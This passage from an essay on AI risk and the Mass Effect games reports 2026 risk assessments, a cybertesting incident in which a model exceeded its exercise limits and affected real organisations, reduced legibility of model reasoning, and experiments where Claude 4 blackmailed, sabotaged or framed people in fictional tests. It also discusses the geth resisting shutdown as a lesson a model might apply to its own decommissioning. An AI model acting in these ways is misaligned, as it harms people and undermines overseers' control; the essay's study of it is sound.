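In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from its models' misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

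Safety that depends on models' limited abilities weakens as the models improve. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Faster research could produce the sudden shifts in power that worry Goldstein.

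AI models have already taken unauthorized actions outside fictional tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organizations. This looks more like a model pursuing its task past the set limits than one seeking freedom, and it was far from a catastrophe.

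Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Good test scores may mean only that a model learned in training to do well on the tests. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. The Council's inspectors had a similar difficulty with VIs that imitated sentience. In Goldstein's terms, the conditions for an information failure already exist, even if those for a war do not.

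### Mass Effect in the debate about AI

A few critics have connected the series with real AI. Superjump's *Superintelligence, Black Seas of Infinity, and Mass Effect* discusses the Reapers as an image of superintelligence and says the games "almost nailed" the most terrifying kind of villain. Unwinnable's *Another Look* is more sceptical of the fear of AI. It compares Elon Musk, who told American governors that AI threatens the existence of civilization, to a particularly Renegade Shepard and to the players who pressed BioWare to change the ending.

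There is no evidence that Mass Effect influenced safety research. The Catalyst resembles a misspecified AI, but that idea is decades older than the games.

### Stories as training material

Fiction can affect AI more directly, because language models learn from text that includes stories about machines. When Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional test scenarios, Kutasov and colleagues looked for the cause. They concluded that safety training had covered ordinary conversations but few situations in which the model acts by itself. As a result, the model apparently treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. The researchers think it most likely learned how such AIs behave from science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

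To test the idea, the researchers generated new stories in which an AI follows Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. The stories were not about blackmail or similar dilemmas. The researchers trained a base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, on 14 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of this fiction, then gave it ordinary conversation training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model that was not trained on the stories. A larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

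Other experiments compared ways of teaching good behaviour through example conversations. The rates below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
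| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Reasons worked much better than good conduct alone. The advice worked as well as the largest set, even though it involved far less text and did not resemble the tests. It also did better on a separate, broader audit.

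These experiments support the idea that stories matter, but they do not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. The researchers added stories about good AIs without removing the hostile ones, and good stories might help whatever the original cause was. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories made the difference, and they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models. In December 2026, Lindsey, who leads related work at Anthropic, cautioned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so success on one set of tests may not carry over to others.

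Mass Effect's dialogue is widely available in fan transcripts and wikis, so language models have probably learned from some of it, but no published experiment isolates its effect. Its influence would be mixed. EDI's explanation of why she would risk her existence for Joker is close to the kind of story the researchers wrote, which includes the character's reasons, but the Catalyst says that created minds always rebel. The geth are harder to classify because they are sympathetic but resist a shutdown order by force. A reader can conclude that the quarians wronged them, but a model that applied the same lesson to its own decommissioning would be doing what Anthropic was trying to prevent.
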